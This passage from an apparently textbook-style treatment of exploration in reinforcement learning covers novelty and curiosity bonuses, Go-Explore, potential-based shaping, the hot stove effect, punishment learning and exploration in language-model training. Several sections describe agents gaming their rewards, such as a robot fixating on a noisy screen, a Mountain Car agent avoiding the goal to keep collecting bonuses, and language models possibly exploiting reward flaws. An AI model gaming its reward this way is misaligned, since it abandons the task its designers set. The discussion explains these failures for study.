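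The usual guarantee for R-MAX limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy is much worse than the best policy from its current state. The guarantee can hold even in an environment with traps, but it does not protect the agent from them. Once a robot has fallen down a stairwell, for example, every policy from there is equally poor, so no further steps count as mistakes.

*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) describes a version of PSRL that runs without resets. It divides continuous time into artificial episodes and follows one policy in each. Starting a new artificial episode changes the robot's policy but does not move the robot. UCB1 has a more direct problem with irreversible actions because it begins by pulling every lever once. If lever C broke the machine, the agent would break it within the first three pulls and lose the 0.8 points a round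 it could have earned from B.

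## Bonuses for novelty and surprise

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of hazards and collects keys to open doors. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that an agent taking random actions there earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Until then, every reward is 0, and if the agent's estimates also start at 0, the error in its learning rule stays at 0 and it learns nothing. An ε-greedy or softmax agent then does no better than the coin-tossing robot in the long corridor.

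In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone did not find it in any trial.

Designers could place extra rewards along the way by hand, but they would need to know the way. A common alternative is for the agent to calculate an extra reward for itself whenever it meets something unfamiliar:

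total reward = task reward + weight × bonus

The learning algorithm treats the sum of the task reward and the bonus like any other reward. If a distant room brings a bonus, the estimated values of the states leading to it rise too, and the agent learns to go there. As the room becomes familiar, the bonus should shrink, so that the task reward determines what the agent does.

### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

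When there are few states, the agent can count its visits to each one and use a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the count. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting doesn't work when the states are video game screens, because the same screen seldom appears twice and almost every screen gets the same bonus.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which also reflects visits to similar screens:

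1. Train a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far.
2. When a screen appears, note its probability p.
3. Let the model learn from the screen, and note the new probability p′.
4. Calculate the pseudo-count N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p).
5. Add 0.05/√(N + 0.01) to the reward.

The formula comes from treating p as N visits out of n, and p′ as N + 1 visits out of n + 1. If seeing a screen once raises its probability from 0.010 to 0.012, its pseudo-count is about 5, even if that exact screen had never appeared before. The agent receives a bonus of 0.02 for it, compared with 0.5 for a screen with a pseudo-count of zero.

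Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road. The pseudo-count for a successful crossing was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, although it stayed well below that number.

"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" (2016) proved that, for a density model that averages several models by Bayes' rule, the information gain from a screen is at most 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen that screen. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little. Rewarding each step's information gain therefore has the same weakness, which a bonus that shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N, avoids.

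### Prediction error

Another bonus, often called curiosity, rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicted badly. In the version that Burda and colleagues studied, each step works as follows:

1. A neural network turns the present screen into a short list of numbers, called features.
2. A second network predicts the features of the next screen from the present ones and the chosen action.
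3. The agent acts, and the squared difference between the predicted and actual features becomes the bonus.
4. The second network trains on what happened, so the same event brings a smaller bonus next time.

With this bonus added, agents in the nine-room maze typically learned to reach the goal every time. The choice of features mattered. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details made up most of the error. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well.

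Burda and colleagues also trained agents on 48 Atari games with the bonus alone and no task reward. Depending on the features, these agents outscored a random player in 70 or 75 per cent of the games, though they did worse than random play in some others. Dying sends the agent back to the start of a game, which it can already predict, so it learns to stay alive. Game designers also tend to put points where players will find something new. Nobody lays out a delivery robot's building that way, so curiosity alone would probably serve the robot less well than it served the agents in these games.

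### Random network distillation

An agent's prediction can fail because it has little similar experience, because the outcome is a matter of chance, because the predictor lacks some necessary information, or because training went badly. Only lack of experience is a good reason to explore. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to isolate it by changing what the agent predicts:

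1. Create a "target" network with random weights and never train it.
2. Feed it the current screen. Its output has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same screen.
3. Train a second network to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent visits.
4. Use the squared difference between the two outputs as the bonus.

The second network becomes accurate on screens like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. Randomness in what happens next adds no error, because neither network has to predict the next screen.

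The agent estimates the value of bonuses and task rewards separately, so that it can treat the end of a game differently for each. It counts future bonuses beyond the end of the current game, because a player who dies attempting a difficult jump to a secret room can explore again in the next game. It counts task rewards only until the current game ends. If it also counted task rewards from later games, it could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

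Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge but seldom finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last two doors stand one behind the other. To save keys for them, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to offset this lost reward, and concluded that their method handles short-term choices but not plans of this length.

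### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that earlier algorithms failed for two reasons. They lost track of promising places, and the random actions they took on the way back often stopped them from getting there. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps a record of places and separates the return trip from the exploration:

1. Shrink each screen to a small, coarse grey image, and treat screens with the same image as one "cell".
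2. For every cell reached so far, store the best route to it.
3. Pick a cell, favouring promising ones, and go back to it by loading a saved copy of the game.
4. Take 100 random actions from there, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that the agent gets somewhere.
5. Store any new cells and any better routes, then repeat from step 3.
6. Finally, train a policy on the best routes, with random disturbances so that it can recover when something goes wrong.

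Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Adding a count bonus based on Go-Explore's cells did not help, even with 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore used. The policies trained from Go-Explore's routes succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

A robot in a real building can't load a saved copy of the world, but another version of Go-Explore trains a policy to travel back to the chosen cell. This version takes longer because the agent has to make every trip, and a real robot would also have to avoid serious damage along the way.

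### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

Progress on this game was a standard measure of exploration methods for several years, but test conditions varied too much for a simple ranking. Many tests use "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so memorizing a sequence of button presses is not enough.

| Method | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | For comparison |
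| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 6,600 | Best run, within 100 million frames |
| PPO without a bonus (2018) | 2,497 | Average; sticky actions, about 2 billion frames |
| Prediction error (2018) | 400 | As for PPO |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 | As for PPO |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 | Average; saved games during exploration, sticky actions in the final test |
| Go-Explore, travelling back by policy | 97,728 | Average; no saved games, but cells built from room, position, keys and level |
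| Go-Explore, with saved games and the same cells | 1,731,645 | Average; sticky actions in the final test |

The last score is above the human record of 1.2 million, but it depended on people specifying which features of the game mattered. They could not do this for an environment they had not foreseen.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames for each. On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points, and the newer bonuses did no better. On five of the six games usually considered hard to explore, bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy exploration. On easier games they generally made no difference or lowered the score. The researchers had tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, and their version of random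 network distillation left out techniques that had been important to its original score. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the apparent progress came from longer training and better learning algorithms.

### The noisy television

Prediction error scored only 400 in the table because of the sticky actions. Near a doorway, the agent could not predict whether the game would repeat its last step and carry it into the next room. Its predictions kept failing however long it trained, so it kept earning bonuses by moving back and forth between two rooms.

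An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching random noise, which researchers call the noisy television problem. Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent had the same problem and might stare at a detuned television forever. Burda and colleagues put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

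A bonus for surprise never fades when the source is noisy, whereas information gain fades as the agent learns that the source is random. For example, if the agent starts with no idea how biased a coin is, the expected gain from another toss after n tosses is roughly 0.7/n bits. After a hundred tosses it is below 0.01 bits, so the agent would learn more by exploring almost anything else.

Information gain is hard to calculate with large neural networks, so researchers have tried substitutes. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy TV problem and its first proposed solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. That solution rewards the agent when its prediction error falls, which can't continue for long if it is watching static. In a later solution, the agent predicts only features that its actions can affect. This excludes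 a television across the room, but fails if the agent holds the remote control.

Novelty bonuses can also fail when a screen shows endless different pictures, because each new picture has a visit count of zero and so earns a bonus. Random network distillation can handle randomness in what happens next, but *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) notes that an agent can still get stuck if the noise is so varied that its network never learns to predict the fixed random network's output. Rewarding the agent for correct predictions instead can leave it facing a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

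### People in a noisy environment

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are drawn to noise in the same way. Participants saw an image on a screen and chose one of three disks below it, which took them to another image. The environment had 61 images, or states. Six formed a path to the goals, two set people back to the start of the path, three were goals, and the other 50 made up a useless region. People could enter this region from the fourth state on the path. There, two of the three disks led to another of the 50 images at random, and the third led back to the path.

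The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed 57. Each had to find a goal five times, knowing that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The path almost always led to the same goal, whose value the researchers had assigned at random. On their first success, 21 people found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

People who had found a less valuable goal searched longer afterwards and spent more of their time in the useless region. This was reasonable at first, since a better goal existed. But the 2-franc group searched as long in later rounds as in earlier ones, although they could have worked out that the region was useless. Some of the 4-franc group also kept visiting it, even though there was nothing better left to find. Poor memory doesn't explain this, because 30 of the 57 could reconstruct the whole path afterwards.

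Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning algorithms to the choices. Three each added a different bonus, for novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth had none. The algorithm with the novelty bonus best predicted the behaviour of people outside the fitted sample. It predicted over 40 per cent of individual choices in the first round and over 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When visits are spread over 50 images, each image stays fairly new for a long time, so a novelty bonus fades slowly.

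The fitted models have about 30 parameters, and the researchers describe them as summaries of behaviour that may not match what happens in people's minds. Participants also lost nothing but time by exploring. The experiment shows that people can over-explore a noisy region, but not how much they would give up to do it.

### When the bonus replaces the goal

A bonus is meant to help the agent earn task reward, but the agent maximizes the sum of task reward and bonus. Suppose the delivery robot can get a return of 17 by going through the door, or stop in front of a flickering screen that gives a bonus of 4 on every move. With a reward of −1 per move and a discount factor of 0.9, watching forever has a total return of (4 − 1)/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Watching the screen therefore maximizes the robot's total return, although its task return is −10. Any lasting bonus above 2.7 per move would have this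 effect.

In Montezuma's Revenge, once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This behavior is harmless in a game, but a robot with the same bonus might keep approaching the edge of a stairwell.

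Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give an example from Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car in a valley must roll back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag on a hill. The car loses 1 point per step until it gets there. They added a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley. At first the car climbed higher, but it ended up avoiding the flag, because reaching it would end the episode and stop the bonuses.

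### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found in 1999 a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. Moving from s to s′ then earns

bonus = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the flickering screen has a potential of 40 and every other state has 0. The robot gets 0.9 × 40 = 36 for arriving at the screen, but each later move it spends there earns 36 − 40 = −4. If it stays forever, the discounted losses add up to 36, so it gains nothing by watching the screen.

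The same cancellation happens on any route. In the discounted sum, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only −φ(start), provided that potentials are bounded and are zero wherever an episode ends. Every policy's return from a given start then changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Any other bonus that depends only on the states and the action will change the best policy in some environment.

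A potential function that depends only on the current state can reflect how close a robot is to its goal, but not how much it has learned. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards. This history determines the agent's belief, so the potential can also reflect what the agent has learned.

A training process can search for a good learning algorithm by judging each candidate on its average return over many environments. If the bonus has the form γφ(new history) − φ(old history), where γ is the discount factor and φ assigns a number to each history, the best algorithm with the bonus is also the best without it. No other form guarantees this in every case. The bonus must go only to the training process and not into the history, where the agent could mistake it for evidence about the environment.

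The other result covers an ordinary agent learning a policy for one environment. It also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall during training. For any tolerance, after some point in training, the policy with the highest total return has a task return within that tolerance of the best possible. This is because the potential can rise by a given amount only a finite number of times before reaching its limit, and after the last such rise the bonus can no longer give a bad policy an advantage of more than that amount.

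Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried so far. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the rewarding one. A bonus for varied recent choices, which doesn't meet the conditions, kept the agent switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

In Mountain Car, using the car's current distance from the bottom as the potential was safe but did not help, possibly because the car lost points every time it rolled back. With a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the car learned to reach the flag sooner. Similarly, for the noisy television problem, the potential can be the agent's best accuracy so far at predicting a fixed set of events, which it cannot keep raising by watching static.

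Both results concern the policy or algorithm with the highest return, which training may not find. Neither limits what the agent loses or breaks while exploring.

### Novelty in the answers of language models

Language models learn to solve mathematics problems by similar trial and error. The model writes several answers, a checking program gives 1 to each correct one and 0 to the rest, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing, like an agent that finds no reward in Montezuma's Revenge. There is evidence that standard training mostly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do.

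Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, added a bonus for answers that differ from the others. They took the model's internal activations, averaged them over the answer and compressed them into a list of 512 numbers, h. The bonus is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over the comparison answers

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small positive constant. This works like a visit count for directions. If λ is 1 and every h has length 1, an answer that points the same way as n earlier ones scores 1/(1 + n), while one at right angles to them all scores 1.

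The researchers first used the score without any training, to pick a small, varied set from a large pool of answers. For Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, this was over 50 per cent more efficient than picking at random on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, measured by the number of answers checked before finding a correct one. The gain was largest on hard problems. Weaker models gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed when the answers were generated with a setting that makes a model's output more random, probably because incoherent answers look novel but are no more likely to be right.

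In training, they added the bonus to the reward for correctness, comparing each answer only with the others written for the same problem in the same batch. They tested a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. After training with the bonus, the model was as likely to produce at least one right answer in 80 attempts as it was in 256 attempts after standard training. Standard training had made the model worse than the untrained one when many attempts were allowed. The bonus prevented this, but slightly lowered performance when only a few attempts were allowed.

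In these tasks, a program can recognize a correct answer, which limits the harm from rewarding a strange one. Without such a check, encouraging exploration may also encourage the model to exploit flaws in its reward, and Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

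## How reward and punishment affect what is tried next

An agent with no novelty bonus may still explore a great deal or not at all, depending largely on whether the ordinary rewards in its environment are positive or negative.

Suppose a delivery robot has four routes to an office, which earn −1, −2, −3 and −4 points per trip. It keeps a plain average for each route, starts every estimate at 0 and always takes the route with the highest estimate. The first trip brings a punishment, so that route's estimate drops below 0. The other three are still at 0, so the robot takes one of them next, and so on until it has tried all four. It then keeps to the best one. Trying each of the three worse routes once leaves it 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points below what it would have earned by taking the best route every time.

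Adding 5 to every reward makes the routes earn 4, 3, 2 and 1. This changes neither the best route nor the differences between routes. But whichever route the robot takes first now has an estimate above 0, so it never tries another. If it picks the first route at random, it loses an average of 1.5 points a trip compared with always taking the best route, or 1,500 over a thousand trips. The robot gets stuck in a similar way to the two-lever agent, but without any bad luck.

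What matters is whether a reward is above or below the estimates for the untried actions. A designer can therefore change how much an agent explores without meaning to, for instance by charging it a point per move instead of paying it for each delivery. (In tasks where episodes vary in length, adding a constant to every reward can also change which policy is best, because longer episodes collect the constant more often.)

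### Starting estimates set high

A designer who wants the robot to try everything can start its estimates above any reward it is likely to get. Starting at 5 with rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 leads to the same choices as starting at 0 with punishments of −1, −2, −3 and −4, because the learning rule uses only the difference between the reward and the estimate. Similarly, when actions have consequences over many steps and the task never ends, starting every action value at c has the same effect as starting at 0 and subtracting (1 − γ)c from every reward. With γ at 0.9, starting at 20 has the same effect as starting at 0 and subtracting 2 from the reward for each move.

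The step size determines how long the effect of a high starting estimate lasts. With a plain average, the first reward replaces the starting estimate, so the agent is sure to try each action once but may then abandon a good lever after one unlucky result. With a fixed step size of 0.1, each try removes, on average, a tenth of the remaining excess. If a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and its estimate starts at 5, the estimate is still about 0.1 too high on average after 36 tries. This keeps early bad luck from putting the agent off a good lever, but it also makes the agent try every bad lever dozens of times.

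High starting estimates encourage exploration only until they settle. If the building changes after that, nothing prompts the robot to go back to its old routes, whereas the UCB1 bonus for a lever keeps growing while the lever goes unpulled. Both methods lead the agent to try harmful actions.

Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe neophobia, the fear of unfamiliar things, as a low starting value that keeps an animal cautious before it has any experience. With such a low starting value, an agent that always chose the action with the highest estimated value would never approach a new object, but mice approach one, retreat and approach again. Mahajan and Seymour note that a single fixed low value cannot explain this behavior. They describe a proposal in which the animal combines several sets of values with different starting points and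 shifts between them according to how threatened it believes it is.

### The hot stove effect

The result of an action affects how often the agent tries it again. The agent drops actions that give poor results, so it gets no new evidence to correct an estimate that is too low. When it overestimates an action, it keeps using it, and further results soon correct the estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

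A small example shows how strong the effect can be. The robot can wait at its dock, which always earns 0, or run an optional errand. It runs the errand as long as the errand's average reward so far is at least 0, and otherwise waits. In every row of the table, the errand earns 0.2 on average, so the robot should always run it. The rows differ only in the size of the gains and losses.

| Result of each errand | Chance of a gain | Chance that the robot eventually gives up the errand |
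|---|---|---|
| Always +0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| +0.25 or −0.25 | 90% | 11% |
| +0.4 or −0.4 | 75% | 33% |
| +1 or −1 | 60% | 67% |
| +2 or −2 | 55% | 82% |

The robot gives up the first time losses outnumber gains. If p is the chance of a gain, the probability that this ever happens is (1 − p)/p. The robot ends up avoiding the variable errands even though its program doesn't penalize risk. A robot that gives up keeps a negative estimate of an errand worth 0.2, while luckier robots keep going and their estimates settle at 0.2.

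Denrell and March argued that this kind of learning is biased against both new and risky alternatives, and that it can make people and organizations look timid when they are only repeating what has worked. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if the learner tries an alternative less often instead of dropping it. In his example, the true average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but one more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is below 0 in 59 per cent of cases. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias grows to −0.705.

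If an action's true mean reward is 0 and its first two samples average +1, ten more samples bring the expected average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1 and the learner takes only one more, the expected average rises only to −2/3. The learner averages its samples correctly, but it corrects less of the early error after a bad start because it collects fewer samples.

Updating by Bayes' rule solves only part of the problem. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners' beliefs are correct on average across all the values they might be learning about. But when payoffs and starting beliefs are both normally distributed, and learners sample more after good results, more than half of them end up below the average belief, offset by a minority well above it.

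According to Denrell and March, a learner that adapts more slowly or less precisely becomes more willing to try risky and new things, but it also stays with bad ones longer. If the robot gives up only when losses outnumber gains by three, its chance of abandoning the errand that earns or loses 1 falls from 67 to 30 per cent. But if the errand is a bad one, with a 60 per cent chance of a loss, the robot loses 3 points instead of 1 before it gives up.

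### Learning punishment separately

An agent that adds rewards and punishments together can lose information about the punishments. If a robot loses 5 points for collisions on a route and then earns 20, its estimate of the route's value is positive and doesn't show that the collisions happened.

Q-learning, the algorithm on which DQN builds, loses information about punishment in another way. It estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose that driving into a stairwell carries a penalty of 10 points and that the robot can always turn round without penalty. One square from the edge, moving forward has a value of −10. Two squares away, it has a value of 0, because the best next action is to turn round. The estimates therefore don't reflect the danger until the last square, although a robot that is still exploring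 may well not turn round there.

Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour proposed a remedy called MaxPain in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017). The agent keeps two sets of action values. One predicts reward, assuming the best action follows, and the other predicts punishment, assuming the worst action follows. With γ at 0.9, moving towards the stairwell now has a punishment value of −10 from one square away, −9 from two and −8.1 from three. The agent combines the two sets to choose an action. Elfwing and Seymour found that this improved early exploration and made it much safer in a grid world and a version of the mountain car task.

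Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, tested whether the worst-case rule matters. Their rule has an adjustable setting that ranges from assuming the agent will take the best next action, through averaging over all actions, to assuming it will take the worst. In two small environments, punishments spread effectively to earlier states only when the setting went past the average towards the worst.

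Separate punishment values are hard to learn because an agent that avoids punishment collects little data about it. Wang and Uchibe point out that the agent's store of experience fills up with successful and careful behaviour. They sorted experiences into two stores, one for each set of values, according to whether the reward-seeking or the punishment-seeking policy was more likely to have produced them. In simulated mazes, a wheeled robot did better with two stores than with one.

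Worst-case prediction can also make an agent fear places it could cross safely. For example, a corridor past a stairwell gets a bad punishment value if every square in it is one wrong turn from a fall. Mahajan and Seymour's review describes a model of anxiety with the same mechanism, in which a person who expects to make bad choices comes to fear situations far from any actual threat.

### Fear that weakens as uncertainty falls

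How much weight should the punishment values get? Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, studied this with an agent that has an ordinary Q-learning system and a separate fear system. The fear system predicts future punishment in each state and ignores reward. It then strengthens a fixed set of withdrawal actions:

strength of an action = (1 − ω) × action value + ω × predicted punishment

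The second term applies only to withdrawal actions, and predicted punishment enters it as a positive number. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. The agent converts the strengths into choice probabilities with a softmax function.

In the first test, the agent crossed a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1, and each painful square on the grid carried a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten went sideways by chance. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent with ω fixed at 0.5 received less pain than one using Q-learning alone, but took more steps. With ω at 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it avoided the painful squares so strongly that it took a very long time to find the goal.

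Mahajan and colleagues then let ω vary with the agent's recent prediction errors, so that fear had more influence when the agent's predictions were often wrong. This agent suffered almost as little pain as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling to 0 because the sideways moves kept causing prediction errors. UCB1, by contrast, tries uncertain actions more.

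A second test shows a drawback of constant fear. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1. The right arm led to a reward of 1, but to reach it the agent had to cross painful squares with a total penalty of at least 0.5. The right arm was still slightly better after discounting, and Q-learning alone chose the two arms about equally often. As ω rose, the agent visited the right arm less. This limited its losses, but it also learned less about the way to the larger reward and so tended to settle for the smaller one.

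According to Mahajan and Seymour's review, the advantage of a separate fear memory is that no later reward, however large, can overwrite it. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a single system that weighted punishments more heavily might behave in much the same way, and they do not claim that this kind of caution requires a second system.

Their simulations also do not show how well the method would work in a novel environment. The researchers trained the withdrawal actions beforehand in the same grid, using only punishments, as a stand-in for evolution. They also tuned the settings that control ω separately for each environment. A robot in an unforeseen building would have had neither this training nor this tuning. The fear values also started at 0, so the agent had to experience some pain before fear could guide it.

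To look for the same pattern in people, the researchers asked 28 volunteers in virtual reality to touch a jellyfish or pull back from it. A wrong choice led to a painful shock 80 per cent of the time and a right one 20 per cent. For two of the four colours of jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the experiment. The volunteers received an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials, compared with the 120 expected from guessing. Direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no significant effect of uncertainty on withdrawal. A model with a varying ω did fit the data better than one with a fixed ω, but uncertainty only ever fell during the experiment, so the better fit might reflect some other change over time.

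### Rewarded and punished actions in policy-gradient training

The agents described so far estimate the value of actions and then choose among them. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. These methods dominate reinforcement learning on language models, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The policy scores every action and turns the scores into probabilities by softmax. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, making one action more likely makes the others less likely.

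Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what a single reward does to the scores. If the agent takes action a and receives R, which is either +1 or −1, then

change in the score of a ∝ R × P(a) × (1 − P(a))

change in the score of any other action b ∝ −R × P(a) × P(b)

Suppose the robot takes the first of four actions. With a constant of proportionality of 2, which is large so that the effect is easy to see, the probabilities change as follows:

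| Action | Before | After a reward for action 1 | After a punishment for action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 30% | 18% | 43% |
| 3 | 15% | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 5% | 4% | 6% |

The reward shifts probability toward the action the robot has just taken, so the robot is more likely to repeat that action and be rewarded for it again. The punishment divides the probability that action 1 loses among the other three actions, and the likelier ones gain most. Punishment does not always make the robot's choices more varied. If the robot had been punished for taking action 4, action 1 would have gained most, and the probabilities would have become slightly less even.

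Many training methods measure each reward against an average. GRPO, a common method for language models, has the model write several answers to a problem and scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. Adding 5 to every reward therefore has no effect, although it completely changed the delivery robot's behaviour. If one answer out of eight is right, its positive score is seven times as large as each wrong answer's negative score.

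### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues tested reward and punishment separately. They trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model generated eight answers per problem, and a program checked them. One version learned only from its right answers, each rewarded with +1, and another learned only from its wrong answers, each punished with −1. Training therefore never directly reinforced a correct solution in the second version.

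They then measured the percentage of test problems the model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The table shows the results for the MATH test set and the harder AIME 2025. The mixed version in the last row used both right and wrong answers but gave the right ones a tenth of the weight.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
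| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Mixed, right answers at a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, a model that learned only from wrong answers did nearly as well as one trained with GRPO on the first attempt, and no worse than the untrained model at 256 attempts. Learning only from right answers left the model worse than the untrained one at 256 attempts. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are smaller than they look, since the gap between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem out of 30.

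The formulas account for much of this. When a wrong answer contains a word that the model was almost certain to write, such as an ordinary piece of grammar, the factor 1 − P(a) is close to zero and the punishment hardly changes the word's probability. This is useful because every word in a wrong answer receives the same punishment, including the words in its correct steps. Training on a problem also stops once the model no longer gets it wrong, so it does not keep making an answer the model already knows more likely. Zhu and colleagues found that learning from wrong answers left the model's answers nearly as varied as before training, whereas learning from right answers quickly made them much more alike.

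Punishment could work this well only because the model already gave some probability to good answers. If an agent considers a thousand answers equally likely and one is right, ruling out a wrong one raises the chance of the right one only from 1/1,000 to 1/999. Zhu and colleagues describe negative-only training as refining what a model already knows rather than teaching it new behaviour. Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, fit that description. It can reason at length before answering, and in that mode it solved 94.5 per cent of the MATH problems on the first attempt. With that mode switched off, punishing wrong answers in training brought it to 94.0 per cent, while rewarding right answers brought no improvement.

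*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors, so it trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning as training examples.

### New solutions or a narrower range

Training can raise the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt while lowering the share it solves when given several attempts. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. With ten attempts at each problem, it will solve 97 per cent of them on average. If training makes it certain to solve five of the problems and unable to solve the other five, its score with one attempt rises from 30 to 50 per cent, but its score with ten attempts falls from 97 to 50 per cent.

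In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning on language models mostly makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Their trained models beat the originals when both had a few attempts but fell behind when both had many. Most of Zhu and colleagues' results for the usual methods agree. On MATH, a model trained with GRPO scored 13 points higher than the untrained model with one attempt and 1.4 points lower with 256.

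However, a model can get the right answer within 256 attempts by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Some of the untrained model's 46.7 per cent may therefore come from lucky guesses, in which case the comparison understates what training added.

The loss of variety also depends on the training method. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it was greatest when training only rewarded right answers and absent when training only punished wrong ones. Tuyls and colleagues prevented a similar loss by adding a bonus for unusual answers. These experiments used small models and a few thousand school problems, with a few answers to each. A model that trains for much longer on harder problems has more chances to find a solution it rarely or never produced before, and a single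 reward for that solution makes the model more likely to produce it again.

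## Estimating an action's value without taking it

An agent may have evidence about an action it has never taken. Another agent may have taken the action and left a record, or the action may resemble ones the agent knows. A simulator might predict the result, or a person might judge a description of it. A delivery robot could use any of these sources to assess a freight lift before riding in it. Each source depends on an assumption that can fail in a novel environment.

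### Reweighting old records

Suppose an old policy acted for 1,000 rounds, taking action B with probability 0.1 each time. It took B 100 times, and B paid 1 on 60 of them. To estimate what a new policy would have earned, importance sampling counts only the rounds in which the new policy would have taken the recorded action, and divides each reward by the probability of that action under the old policy:

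estimate = (1/n) × Σ match × reward / p

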